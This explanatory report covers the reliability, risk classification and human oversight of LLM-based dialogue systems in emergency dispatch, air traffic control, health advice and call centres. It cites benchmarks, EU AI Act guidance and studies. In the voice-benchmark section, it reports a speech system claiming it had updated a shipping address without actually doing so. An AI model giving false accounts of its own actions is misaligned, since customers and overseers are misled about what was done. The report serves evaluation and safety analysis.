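# Trustworthy dialogue systems in high-risk settings and the role of human decision-makers

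## High-risk conversations and the people who decide in them

A dialogue system is software that exchanges turns of speech or text with a person, or that follows a conversation between people and contributes to it. Phone menus and the chatbots on hospital websites are both dialogue systems. Most new ones run on a large language model (LLM), a model trained on large amounts of text to produce language. LLMs have brought dialogue systems into work that earlier ones were too clumsy for, such as interviewing patients, taking calls at police and ambulance centres, and advising bank staff. Speech software is also reaching air traffic control. In these settings, a wrong or late answer can kill someone, endanger a flight or wipe out a household's savings.

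Many people think dialogue systems in high-risk settings should assist the person who decides, not replace them. Judging this view requires understanding how the systems work, who decides now and how quickly, and what makes one conversation more dangerous than another.

### From scripted menus to speech models

The oldest kind of dialogue system still in wide use is the scripted menu. A designer writes every sentence the caller can hear and every branch the call can take, and the caller chooses between branches by pressing keys or saying one of a few expected words. Because everything is written in advance, a tester can check the whole system before the line opens. Scripted menus fail mostly when a caller's problem isn't on the menu, which leaves the caller with no way to continue.

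To let people speak in their own words, engineers split a dialogue system into modules. Henderson, Sinha and colleagues (2017), in *Ethical Challenges in Data-Driven Dialogue Systems*, describe the standard chain of six. Suppose a caller says that her husband fell and won't wake up. A speech recogniser turns the sound into text, and a language interpreter turns the text into something like a filled-in form (adult, fall, unresponsive). A state tracker records what the call has established and what is still missing, such as the address and whether he is breathing. A response generator picks the next move (ask about breathing), a natural language generator puts it into words, and a speech synthesiser speaks them. Each module works only from the output of the one before, so if the recogniser drops the word "won't", the interpreter can't check the audio to recover it.

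An LLM can do the work of all four middle modules. It receives the transcript so far, together with written instructions from the organisation that runs the line, and produces the next reply. Callers can then say anything in any order, which is a large gain, but nobody has written the replies in advance and no tester can test every path a conversation could take. Many organisations also give the model tools, which are commands it can send to other software, such as to book a slot, block a card, open an incident or transfer the call. A misunderstanding can then lead to an action before any person has looked at it.

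Speech-to-speech models process audio without first converting it to text. An encoder cuts the incoming sound into short coded units, the model predicts the units of a reply, and a decoder turns those into audio. The model therefore has access to sounds that a transcript loses, such as slurred words, a gasp or shouting in the background, and it can reply faster. But a chain of recogniser, LLM and synthesiser leaves text at every step, which other software can check before the caller hears anything and an investigator can read afterwards. In a speech-to-speech system, the transcript is a by-product and may differ from what the model processed. Some speech models produce text alongside the audio, which narrows the difference.

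These concerns predate today's LLMs. Henderson and colleagues wrote in 2017 that safety and ethics in dialogue systems were "rarely discussed in the literature or in practice", and described dangers including bias, leaks of private data and replies that change with trivial changes of wording. To test the last of these, they took 20 opening sentences, made 1,000 small spelling changes and six paraphrases of each, and fed them to a model trained on Reddit conversations. The model agreed when told that the film *Inside Out* was really funny, but when one letter was missing from "Inside", it replied that it hadn't found the film very funny. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the misspelt sentences about politics scored 0.94 against the originals, while the replies to them scored 0.75 against the original replies. For films, the figures were 0.93 and 0.67.

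Current LLMs easily handle a missing letter, so the numbers don't show how well present systems perform. The kind of failure is still relevant, because speech recognisers often produce garbled text and two frightened people rarely describe the same fact in the same words.

### Three roles in a conversation

The damage an error can do depends a good deal on where the system sits in the conversation.

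In the first role, the system talks to the public. It takes a call about a noise complaint, books a clinic visit or asks a patient about symptoms. No professional is on the line unless the system transfers the call, so its mistakes reach the caller directly.

In the second, the system listens while a member of the public talks to a professional, and advises the professional through a transcript, a highlighted word or an alert. CISA (2025), the US government's cybersecurity and infrastructure agency, describes an example from Hamilton County, Tennessee, where software picks out keywords in 911 calls and alerts a supervisor, who can then follow the critical ones live. Here the professional also hears the caller and can compare the advice with what the caller said, although a missing alert is harder to notice than a wrong one.

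Callers may not know that AI is analysing their call. Seattle's fire department used AI for more than two years to analyse medical 911 calls, according to EMS1's *Report finds Seattle 911 EMS calls monitored by AI without public disclosure* (2026). A 2019 memo had warned that such software could introduce bias by accent, disability and race. The department went live in 2023 without addressing the warning, according to FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026), and experts have since called for it to suspend the system until a public evaluation is complete. The warning is weaker evidence than a measured error rate, but it is plausible because the software has to recognise callers' speech even if it never speaks to them.

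In the third role, the system talks only with the professional. For example, a doctor asks it about a drug interaction, a call-centre agent asks what the returns policy allows, or a trainee controller practises with a simulated pilot. The patient or customer is absent, so the system has only the information the professional gives it. If a doctor forgets to mention a patient's kidney disease, the system's answer will probably not account for it.

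A product can change roles within one call. Software that answers a non-emergency line is in the first role until it transfers the caller to a dispatcher. If it then stays on the line to transcribe, it moves to the second role.

### Who decides, and how fast

From here on, "human decision-maker" means the person who has the authority, information and time to change the course of action. The term excludes anyone who lacks one of these and can therefore only observe the decision or sign off on it.

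On emergency calls, the dispatcher makes the decisions. Here the term means anyone who answers the call, judges its urgency, sends help or instructs the caller, since large centres split these tasks between several people. Within a minute or so, the dispatcher makes the first decisions about what is wrong, how urgent it is and what to send. If the patient's heart has stopped, brain damage begins within minutes, usually before an ambulance can arrive. The dispatcher therefore has to recognise cardiac arrest from the caller's description, sometimes over a bad line, and get somebody at the scene to start chest compressions.

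Air traffic controllers assign each aircraft an altitude, heading, speed and runway. The pilot keeps final authority over the aircraft and can refuse an instruction. Away from airports, controllers using radar commonly keep aircraft at the same altitude at least five nautical miles apart. Two jets flying towards each other at 450 knots each close at 900 knots, or 15 nautical miles a minute, so they cover five miles in 20 seconds. Giving one instruction and hearing the pilot repeat it can take half that time. Controllers plan well ahead to avoid working with so little time, but a misheard altitude can still put two aircraft in that position.

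Medical decisions can take minutes, as when a nurse sorts patients in an emergency department, or weeks, as they may when a specialist is working out a diagnosis. The clinician decides what is probably wrong, what to do about it and how soon, and the patient decides whether to accept the plan. A slower pace leaves more chances for a second look, for example when a pharmacist queries a dose or a test result doesn't fit the diagnosis. But it also means that a missed diagnosis can go undetected for a long time before anyone has a reason to doubt the notes.

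In call centres, it is less clear who decides. Company rules, spending limits and software permissions often determine what happens with refunds, cancellations and blocked cards, and a supervisor or fraud team holds the actual authority, although the agent on the phone appears to decide. Replacing an agent who can only read out what the screen allows removes less human judgement than replacing one who can stop a payment. The time available to decide ranges from days for a billing dispute to minutes when money is leaving an account.

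### What makes a conversation high-risk

A high-risk setting is one in which a wrong, missing or late answer can cause serious harm that is hard to undo. Serious harms include death, injury and the loss of a family's savings. In practice, how hard the harm is to undo depends on the time left for correction and the vulnerability of the person speaking.

An error does permanent harm unless somebody notices and corrects it in time. If they do, the result is only some trouble and an apology. The time available can be under a minute for a wrong altitude, but it is months for a wrongly refused refund.

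Vulnerability matters mainly because it lengthens *c*. The caller is usually the first person who can catch a mistake, because they know the address, the symptoms and what happened. Callers catch less when they are in pain, panicking, very young, confused, struggling in a second language or being coached by a fraudster on another phone.

The definition classifies a setting by its stakes and leaves out how often a system errs, because the error rate is a property of the system. A system that answers emergency calls therefore works in a high-risk setting even if it is very accurate. In everyday use, by contrast, "risk" covers both the size of a harm and its likelihood.

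A police line for non-emergencies is hard to classify under this definition. Nearly every call is about parking, noise or a lost wallet, so the line is low-risk if judged by its typical call. But a woman might call to report a burglary and mention that she can hear somebody upstairs. People call the wrong number in an emergency because they misjudge the danger or don't want to make a fuss. If one call in a thousand is a real emergency (an invented rate, for illustration), a line with 100,000 calls a year receives a hundred of them. It seems right to class the line by the worst call it can expect to receive, though the only dangerous task is recognising an emergency and getting the caller to a dispatcher at once.

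An appointment bot told of chest pain is a harder case, because the bot may do its job perfectly and still cause harm. If a patient asks for a visit and mentions a tight chest since this morning, the bot may offer Thursday at ten without telling them to call an ambulance. The patient may also take the offer to mean that Thursday is soon enough. A receptionist with no medical training might well have reacted to the mention of a tight chest. By the definition, a booking line is high-risk at the point where patients describe why they want to be seen, even though its purpose is clerical.

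In call centres, a refund line and a bank's fraud line can share a building, a software supplier and much of a script, yet differ in risk. If the refund line gets it wrong, the customer complains and the company pays later. On the fraud line, a caller reports that a transfer is going out now, and once the money has passed through a few more accounts, the bank may never recover it. The caller is frightened and may still half believe the fraudster. Risk also depends on how much loss the person can absorb, so a refund line isn't always low-risk. If a refund of a month's rent is delayed, someone with nothing else in the account can end up losing their home.

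### The European Union's classification

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has a similarly named legal category, "high-risk" AI systems. A system can qualify because its use is listed in Annex III, or because it is a product, or part of one, covered by a law listed in Annex I, such as the one on medical devices. Providers of high-risk systems have duties that include accuracy, risk management and human oversight. There is a separate duty to tell people that they are dealing with a machine, and Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) points out that it has applied to systems of any risk class since 2 August 2026.

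Point 5(d) of Annex III covers systems for evaluating or classifying emergency calls, for dispatching emergency services or setting their priority, and for sorting emergency patients. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) discuss examples. The Commission presented the draft on 19 May 2026 with no timetable for adoption, and only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act, as SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* notes. The table compares the legal position with the definition given above. The number 112 in the table is the European emergency number.

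| System | By the definition above | Under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Software that assigns urgency to 112 calls | High-risk | High-risk (draft guidelines) |
| Assistant that listens for signs of a life-threatening emergency and helps the call-taker classify the call | High-risk | High-risk (draft guidelines) |
| Chatbot that judges urgency for a mental health crisis service | High-risk | High-risk (draft guidelines) |
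| Transcription of emergency calls, with keywords | High-risk: a wrong address can send help to the wrong street | Outside point 5(d) (draft guidelines) |
| Medical appointment booking | High-risk when patients describe symptoms | Outside point 5(d) (draft guidelines) |
| Refund line | Usually low | Not listed |
| Bank-fraud line | High-risk | Not listed |
| Speech system that advises air traffic controllers | High-risk | Left to aviation rules |

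Most of the disagreements arise because the Act classifies a system by the purpose its provider intends, whereas the definition considers what people may say to it. The European Commission leaves out appointment booking because it "does not relate to life-threatening emergencies", but some people who try to book are having one. The draft is easier to defend on transcription, since the call-taker hears the same call and can catch a wrong street name. But the Commission's own example is a panicking caller on a bad line, where the call-taker would hear less and rely more on the transcript.

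Under the draft, a system can be high-risk even if it assists the person in charge rather than replacing them. The Commission classifies the listening assistant as high-risk, although it describes the assistant as a support for the call-taker. The same applies to software that flags life-threatening calls in a queue but leaves the decision to a human. There is an exemption for narrow procedural or preparatory work, such as a display that shows a commander where the casualties are without ranking them.

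The examples for point 5(d) do not include non-emergency lines. A bot without a function for detecting emergencies seems to fall outside the entry. If its maker adds a function that detects them and transfers the caller, the bot begins to resemble the queue software, because it now separates life-threatening calls from the rest. On that reading, adding the safeguard triggers the legal duties, which gives suppliers a reason to leave it out. One more example in the final guidelines could settle whether such a bot is covered.

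Annex III does not list ordinary call centres, and the Act's entry on credit scoring expressly excludes fraud detection. A call-centre system can still be high-risk because Annex III covers software that monitors and evaluates workers. This includes a program that listens to calls and sends the agent's score to a manager. The European Commission would exclude a program that flags a possible mistake only to the agent, provided it is not designed to push for more output. In this case the law protects the agent but does nothing for a caller who is losing money.

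The high-risk duties are not yet in force. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect six days earlier, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. Software that sorts emergency patients can fall under either annex, and the duties start eight months later if it counts as high-risk through the law on medical devices. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but for systems meant for public authorities the exemption ends on 2 August 2030. An emergency centre run by a public authority could therefore install call-sorting software in 2027 and use it for more than two years before the requirements apply.

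Only a handful of the AI Act's articles apply directly to products under the civil aviation regulation. The amending regulation instead requires the Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules about AI in safety components. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, an annotated edition of the text, counts seven articles of the aviation regulation that gain the same paragraph. Existing aviation authorities keep their powers. Because "taken into account" is a loose phrase, how much of the Act applies to dialogue systems used by air traffic controllers will depend on the rules the Commission adopts.

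### Use in late 2026

The most recent figures come from the "State of AI in Public Safety" survey of 740 American emergency communications professionals, published in early December and reported by Carey (2026) in *Survey*. According to the survey, 42% of 911 centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI. Respondents wanted AI to start with routine tasks, such as transcribing calls, translating and taking non-emergency calls. They broadly agreed that it will never replace human public safety workers.

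"Evaluating" can mean a few meetings with a supplier, so the share of centres that use the software on live calls is lower than 42%, perhaps much lower. The same figure has a different meaning in Built In's *What the Future of Human-AI Collaboration Looks Like for Emergency Response*, where 42% of centres did not use AI yet but were interested. That survey is more helpful on what adopters do. One in four used AI for live transcription and 19% for translation, and 10% were piloting automated call triage or virtual assistants. Automated triage, which European law treats as high-risk, was therefore rare among adopters, but 49% of respondents named it when asked what would most relieve their workload, second only to translation at 55%.

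On non-emergency lines, dialogue systems already talk to the public on their own. These calls usually come in on a separate number, but the same centres answer them as answer emergency calls. According to the US National Criminal Justice Association (NCJA), the systems appeal to understaffed centres because each routine call the software takes frees a dispatcher for emergencies. In 2024 the NCJA reported that fewer than a dozen places, in seven states, were using or testing such systems. By August 2026 the practice had spread enough for NPR to cover it nationally in *How AI is lifting the burden on emergency call centers* (2026). That month, Westcomm Regional Dispatch in Massachusetts announced that it would phase in AI for its non-emergency calls, in several languages (Firehouse, *Massachusetts 9-1-1 Center to Begin Using AI for Non-Emergency Calls*, 2026).

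The professionals in the December survey have a stake in whether they are replaced, so their answer is better evidence of what they expect and want than of what will happen. It is also slightly at odds with their list of tasks to start with. Transcription and translation help a dispatcher who is on the call, but a system that answers the non-emergency line handles the whole call unless it transfers it to a person. Respondents presumably see those calls as routine, and nearly all of them are, but the software has to identify the exceptions, such as a burglary in progress.

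## Reliability: how often, how consistently and at what cost of error

A dialogue system is reliable if it gives acceptable results every time under the conditions of use, including in rare and difficult cases. Engineers have long used a stricter definition, the probability that a system does its job without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that this definition doesn't yet fit LLM-based systems. There is no agreed definition of failure, users can say anything, and the software around the model keeps changing. The Princeton group therefore measures several narrower properties, and a system can do well on one and badly on another.

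### What an average hides

Most published tests report only average accuracy, the share of conversations that a system gets right. Where dangerous cases are rare, this figure can be high even if the system misses all of them. In *Risk-graded Safety for Handling Medical Queries in Conversational AI*, Abercrombie and Rieser (2022) trained a classifier to sort short questions from Reddit, about half of them from a medical forum, as non-medical, non-serious, serious or critical. Over five test runs, it sorted about 88% of the questions correctly but never used the labels "serious" and "critical". It therefore missed such questions all 90 times they came up, including one from somebody who felt about to faint. The classifier is long out of date, but any average over mostly harmless messages has the same weakness.

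Consistency means that the same case gets the same result each time. Rabanser and colleagues describe a system that approves a refund request three times and refuses it twice under identical rules. A robust system keeps working when the input is unusual, as with a strong accent or an odd turn of phrase, or when a database it needs times out. The chatbot whose opinion of *Inside Out* changed because of a missing letter was not robust.

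A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of the decisions it marks as 80% certain, it should get about 80% right. But calibration alone doesn't show which decisions to hand to a person. A system that marks every decision as 70% certain and gets 70% right is perfectly calibrated, yet its confidence is the same for right and wrong decisions. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measure discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure.

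Availability is the share of time in which the system answers. The Princeton group leaves it out because it depends on servers rather than the model's behaviour, but a caller with a burglar upstairs goes without help whichever one fails. The group also excludes the severity of failures from its overall score, because otherwise a system that is harmless 99% of the time and catastrophic 1% of the time would look safe.

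### Succeeding every time

Suppose a system succeeds in 95% of attempts, and each attempt is independent. The chance that it succeeds in all of eight attempts is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. A centre that monitored eight calls would see at least one failure about a third of the time.

The 66% figure holds only if failures occur at random. If the system instead always handles 19 kinds of request out of 20 and always fails on the twentieth, its average is still 95%, but it also gets 95% of requests right eight times out of eight. Real systems fall somewhere between the two, and only repeated attempts at the same request can show where. A consistent failure is easier for the operator to manage, because staff can take over that kind of request once they know about it, but a caller who has such a request won't get a better result by ringing again.

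τ-bench (tau-bench), which the customer-service software company Sierra launched in 2024, made repeated success a standard measure. An LLM plays a customer with a problem, such as a booking to change. The system under test has the company's rules and a set of tools, and at the end a program compares the database with the correct result. A charming conversation that ends in the wrong refund counts as a failure. The benchmark's measure of repeated success, pass^k, is the probability that all *k* runs of a scenario succeed, as *DuplexWorld* (2026) defines it.

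A successor, τ²-bench, added telephone support tasks in which the customer also has to act, for example by changing a setting. *DuplexWorld* reports that success on the first attempt fell by 18 to 25 percentage points when systems had to guide a user instead of acting alone. This matters for emergency calls, where much of the dispatcher's work is getting a frightened person to act.

For their own repeated test, Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each task. They used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24, such as wrong answer keys. Where they could, they also turned off the random sampling that makes LLMs vary their wording. Consistency on a task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs in which the system completes the task. This equals 1 when the system always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 when it succeeds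 in four runs out of five, and 0 when it succeeds half the time.

On Princeton HAL's leaderboard *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, the most accurate system succeeds in 83.1% of runs and has a consistency of 0.77. Another succeeds in 78.5% but has a consistency of 0.50. A much weaker system succeeds in only 32.1% but has a consistency of 0.69, largely because it keeps failing the same tasks. Consistency is therefore useful only alongside accuracy. The most accurate system also has a discrimination of 0.68, where chance would give 0.5, so its confidence is a poor guide to which conversations need checking.

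Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of large gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. They argue that current models are far from accurate enough to be reliable as a matter of course, though they accept that reliability would follow as accuracy approaches 100%. At 99.9% accuracy, for example, a model would have a 99.2% chance of eight successes in a row even if its failures were independent. Twenty-six tasks are too few to rank the systems precisely, but the gap between accuracy and consistency is wide enough to take seriously.

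### Harder tests, with documents and voices

Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* describes two harder versions of the benchmark, released in March 2026. In the banking version, the system has to find the right policy among 698 documents and then carry out the right steps in order, such as freezing a card, opening a dispute and issuing a temporary credit. The best model at the time, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, succeeded in about 25% of tasks. It reached only 40% when Sierra gave it the exact documents it needed, so finding the policy was only part of the difficulty. The best score has since risen to 51.3%, from Qwen3.8 Max, according to Artificial Analysis' *𝜏³-Banking Benchmark*, which is still too low for such a system to handle disputed payments unsupervised.

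*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) is the voice version of the older airline, retail and telecom tasks. It tested three speech products on 278 tasks, first with clean audio and American accents, then with varied accents, background noise, dropped audio and callers who interrupt. GPT-5 completed 85% of the same tasks in text, while the best speech product completed 51% with clean audio and 38% under realistic conditions.

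Two raters examined 91 failed conversations and traced most of the failures to the speech products rather than the simulated caller. The most common problem was identifying the caller. The products got names and email addresses wrong even when the caller spelled them letter by letter, and then could not proceed. Ambulance dispatch also depends on taking down a name or street exactly over a bad line. In one conversation, the system said it had updated a shipping address but had sent no command to do so. In the retail tasks, accents lowered the score of xAI's product by 18 percentage points and that of Google's by only one. Ray and colleagues treat the accent results as indicative because the voices were synthetic.

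Voice systems have improved quickly since. The best score in May was 52.1%, according to *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*. By December, Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* listed Phonic 1.1 at 82.8%, Google's Gemini 4 Live at 75.0% and OpenAI's GPT-Live-1 Astra, which ran with extra instructions, at 74.5%. These scores come from version 2.0 of the test, but an easier test explains little of the rise, because the OpenAI model that scored 35% in the original study scores 38.8% on the new version.

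However, 82.8% is the mean of three trials, according to the Chinese edition of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *语音到语音 AI 模型与服务商排行榜*. The chance of eight successes in a row would be 22% if failures were independent and 83% if the system always failed the same tasks. Artificial Analysis could narrow this range by publishing how often all three trials succeeded.

### How much a clean record proves

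A supplier may report that its system has handled hundreds of conversations without a failure. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* conversations without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate consistent with such a record, at 95% confidence, is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. When *p* is small, that rate is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

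A system that gets through 100 test conversations without a failure could still have a failure rate of 3%. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 conversations without a failure, or about 47,000 if one of them fails. The test conversations must resemble those the system will have in use, and strictly speaking, the test has to be repeated for each new version of the model.

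Rare emergencies make the task much harder. The table uses the invented rate from the non-emergency police line, one emergency in a thousand calls.

| Ordinary calls without a failure | Overall failure rate still possible | Emergencies among them | Share of emergencies the system may still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | Probably none | Anything up to 100% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | About 30 | 10% |
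| 300,000 | 0.001% | About 300 | 1% |

At 100,000 calls a year, the last row takes three years. Testers can't wait that long, so they write the emergencies themselves.

### Whether health chatbots recognise an emergency

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which lets people in the United States connect their medical records and ask for advice. The following month, Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues published a test of it in *Nature Medicine*. They wrote 60 short case descriptions across 21 fields of medicine and presented each in 16 variations, which gave 960 answers. Three physicians had independently rated how urgent each case was. The chatbot did well on cases of moderate urgency, but it rated 52% of emergencies as less urgent than they were and 65% of non-urgent cases as more urgent, according to the American Academy of Family Physicians article *Artificial Intelligence Health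 Tools for the General Public Fall Short*.

The chatbot recognised textbook emergencies such as stroke and severe allergic reaction, but epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) reports that it underrated the urgency of diabetic ketoacidosis (a life-threatening build-up of acid in the blood) and early respiratory failure. In those cases the patient may still sound fairly well, and good advice could make the most difference at that stage.

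Playing down the symptoms moved the advice strongly towards less urgent care, with an odds ratio of 11.7. An odds ratio of that size would raise a 9% chance of too mild an answer to about 54%. Many real patients play down their symptoms. Warnings about suicide were also erratic, sometimes appearing in lower-risk cases and failing to appear in higher-risk ones, according to Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* (2026).

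The chatbot has to get better at distinguishing urgent cases from non-urgent ones, because it both underrated emergencies and alarmed two thirds of the people with nothing urgent. Telling it to treat everything as more serious would catch more emergencies but also cause even more false alarms.

The 960 answers come from only 60 stories, so they are weaker evidence than answers about 960 separate patients would be. The variations test robustness more than consistency, because the wording or circumstances changed between them. The figures also describe the product in its first weeks, and later models may do better. Sumant Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, responded to the study in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*. He expects LLMs to keep improving but thinks the decisive test is real-world triage, where he believes clinicians still do better.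 Written cases also leave out problems that arise when a live user talks to a chatbot, which a randomised study from Oxford examined.

### When to pass a call to a person

How cautious a system should be depends on the loss each kind of mistake causes. Let *p* be the probability that a call is dangerous, *E* the loss from escalating a call (passing it to a person) and *M* the loss from missing a dangerous one. Escalating causes a loss of *E* whether or not the call is dangerous, while keeping the call causes an average loss of *pM*. The system should therefore escalate when *p* is greater than *E*/*M*.

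On a refund line, a miss might cost five times as much as a transfer, so the system should escalate when the risk reaches 20%. On a line where people may report emergencies, *E* is a few minutes of a dispatcher's time and a longer wait for somebody else, and *M* may be a death. If the ratio of *E* to *M* is 1 to 1,000, the system should escalate any call with more than a 0.1% chance of being dangerous. The formula assumes that the person who takes the call will recognise the danger. If they catch only half of the dangerous calls, a transfer prevents half as much harm and the threshold doubles to 0.2%.

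A threshold of 0.1% requires good calibration at very small probabilities. If the system rates a group of calls at 0.05% when the true figure is 0.5%, it will keep them all, even though the expected harm of doing so is five times that of passing them on. Ordinary calibration scores are too coarse to reveal such an error. The most accurate system on the Princeton leaderboard has a calibration score of 0.93, which means its stated confidence and its success rate differ by seven percentage points on average, or 70 times the threshold. That score doesn't carry over directly, because it is for airline bookings and the researchers asked the model to rate its own work afterwards.

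Checking the estimates also takes a lot of data. Ten thousand calls that the system correctly rates at 0.1% contain about ten emergencies, but chance alone could make that five or fifteen. The average call on the imagined police line already has a 0.1% chance of being an emergency, so the system is useful only if it can identify a large group of calls that are much safer than average, such as parking complaints from calm callers.

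An emergency call centre can rely less on the model's confidence estimates by using fixed rules, such as one that sends a call to a dispatcher whenever the caller mentions chest pain or an intruder. These rules cause unnecessary transfers and miss emergencies described in unusual words. But a tester can check them, and they still apply when the model's confidence is badly wrong.

### From hazards to a target

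Safety engineers decide what failure rate they can accept based on the harm a failure would cause. In civil aviation, the target for catastrophic failures is below one in a billion flight hours, while less severe failures are allowed to be more frequent. Nobody has settled on such a figure for dialogue systems, but the same method can be used to derive one.

It begins with a hazard analysis, a systematic search for ways a system could contribute to harm. *Safety Assurance for Patient-Facing Clinical Conversational Agents (CAs)* (Aftab, 2025), a doctoral thesis at the University of York, applies the approach to several medical systems, including one that phones patients for NHS hospitals. In one common technique, the analyst follows each piece of information through the system and considers what happens if it is missing, unwanted, early, late or wrong. For the appointment bot, information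 would be "missing" if the bot ignored a patient's mention of a tight chest, and "late" if the bot asked about symptoms only after offering an appointment.

The analyst then rates each hazard by its worst plausible outcome and by how likely it is, given the protections already in place. For a system that calculates insulin doses for diabetes in pregnancy, the main hazards Aftab identifies are a wrong dose and no dose. A test that only marks the system's answers would miss the cases where it gives no dose.

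Before anyone can set a reliability target, somebody has to decide how much harm is tolerable. The police line receives 100,000 calls a year, of which 100 are emergencies. If the authority accepts at most one missed emergency in ten years, the system may miss at most one in 1,000. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that it meets this target takes 3,000 emergencies without a miss, and the line would need 30 years to receive that many. The authority will therefore have to test the system on recorded or invented emergencies, and will need reasons to believe that these resemble the ones the system will face.

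Those reasons belong in a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Aftab's safety cases are diagrams that place the overall claim above a claim for each hazard, requirements for the system, its language model and its data, and the supporting evidence. They also include separate arguments for trusting the evidence. For the police line, the evidence for the claim "the system transfers every burglary in progress" might be 3,000 simulated calls, and a critic could then challenge the simulation without disputing the whole document. Aftab tested the method by measuring model performance and interviewing people involved. The results suggest that it helps to identify failures and trace their causes, but they do not show that it prevents injuries. Whoever wants to deploy a system also has a motive to write a favourable safety case, so someone independent should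 review it.

The "stated use" matters because the same failure rate can be tolerable in one role and not in another. Rabanser and colleagues point out that a system that succeeds in 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably in the rest may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable when it operates autonomously. Calling it a useful assistant assumes that the person using it notices the failures.

Narrowing the system's scope removes hazards before anyone has to measure them. Abercrombie and Rieser adapted a World Economic Forum scale that grades medical replies from no information, through general information and recommendations, to diagnosis or treatment. A developer could limit a general assistant to general information and allow a specialist one to make recommendations. But this restricts only what the system says. If a caller mentioned a tight chest and the appointment bot refused to discuss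 it, the reply would count as low-risk on the scale even though the caller might be in danger. Even a narrow system therefore needs a way to recognise danger and transfer the call.

Outages need a fallback of their own. A service that is available 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. If calls to the police line come in evenly, about 100 a year would arrive during outages, including one emergency every ten years. Without a fallback, outages alone would use up the authority's whole allowance, leaving none for calls the system misunderstands. The simplest remedy is for the telephone network to send a call to a dispatcher when the system hasn't answered within a few seconds. This rerouting must not depend on the equipment that has failed, and the centre needs enough dispatchers on shift to take the extra calls.

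## Mutual understanding between the system and the person speaking

A system can fail the person it is talking to even when it has the right information, because it misheard them, lacked a fact they never mentioned or gave advice they misread. People guard against such failures by grounding, which means establishing that each speaker has understood the other. In the standard account, set out by the psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan in 1991, one person says something and the other gives some evidence of having understood it, such as a nod, a fitting answer or a repetition. If the evidence is missing or shows a misunderstanding, the first speaker tries again.

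How much evidence of understanding people need depends on what they are doing. Clark and Brennan's standard is understanding good enough for current purposes, which speakers try to reach with as little joint effort as possible. "Mm-hm" is enough for gossip, but someone taking down a phone number usually repeats the digits. High-risk conversations call for strong evidence, but people who are rushed or afraid are tempted to skip it.

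*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Shaikh and colleagues which found that LLMs do far less than people to establish mutual understanding (grounding) and tend to assume it already exists. A fluent, relevant reply looks like evidence of understanding, so the user may not notice that the model has guessed.

Grounding a high-risk conversation requires the system to recognise the person's words, draw out facts they haven't mentioned, confirm what it has understood, and make sure they understand its answer.

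### Readback in air traffic control

Air traffic control has the strictest routine for confirming what was said. The controller gives a clearance (an instruction or permission), the pilot repeats its key elements, and the controller checks the repetition and corrects any mistake. *Towards Proactive Air Traffic Safety with Speech LLMs* (Chung, 2026) gives an example from Prague, where a controller tells a Czech flight to contact the ground controller on 121.9 megahertz. The pilot leaves out the word "contact" and answers with the frequency and the end of the flight's call sign (its name on the radio). The frequency is the part most likely to go wrong, and the call sign shows that the right aircraft has taken the instruction.

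If a pilot misheard a radio frequency as 121.7 and read it back, a controller who was listening could catch the error. Answering "roger" would show only that some message had arrived. However, readback depends on human attention and memory, which can fail when traffic is heavy, as Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SCOPE*.

A listener can repeat an instruction correctly and still misunderstand it. At Tokyo's Haneda airport in January 2024, a controller told the crew of a coast guard plane that they were number one and should taxi to the holding point, where aircraft wait before entering the runway. The crew repeated this correctly but, according to Deng and colleagues, took "number one", their place in the departure queue, as permission to enter the runway. An airliner landed and hit their plane, killing five of the six people on it. Asking the crew what they were about to do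 might have revealed the misunderstanding.

### Recognising the words

Software that checks readbacks or talks to callers first has to recognise what they say. The usual measure is word error rate, the number of words the software gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number spoken. Chung adapted a speech model to air traffic recordings. Its error rate was 1.18% on controllers' speech from a simulator. The best version's error rate was 16.70%, or about one word in six, on real radio traffic with Czech accents, although its training had included similar recordings. The real recordings differ in more than noise, since they include pilots as well as controllers, but a good result on clean speech is still a poor guide to performance on a radio channel.

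Word error rate counts a lost "good morning" the same as a lost altitude. Chung therefore also tested how well the model could pick out the important parts of written transcripts. The F1 score combines the share of items the model picked out that were correct with the share of real items it found, and a perfect score is 1. The model scored 0.955 for call signs, but only 0.667 for commands and 0.674 for values such as altitudes and frequencies. It got every item right in 21 of 56 transmissions.

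Chung blames the low scores mainly on inconsistent labels, one of which counts the word "at" as part of a wind speed. If so, the scores understate the model's accuracy. But the model scored 0.976 or more on its training data, so unfamiliar phrasing probably lowered the scores too. Live use would also add speech recognition errors. Chung cites work by Khalil and colleagues on software that identifies whether a pilot or a controller is speaking. The software scored 0.87 on human transcripts and 0.53 on transcripts from a speech recogniser.

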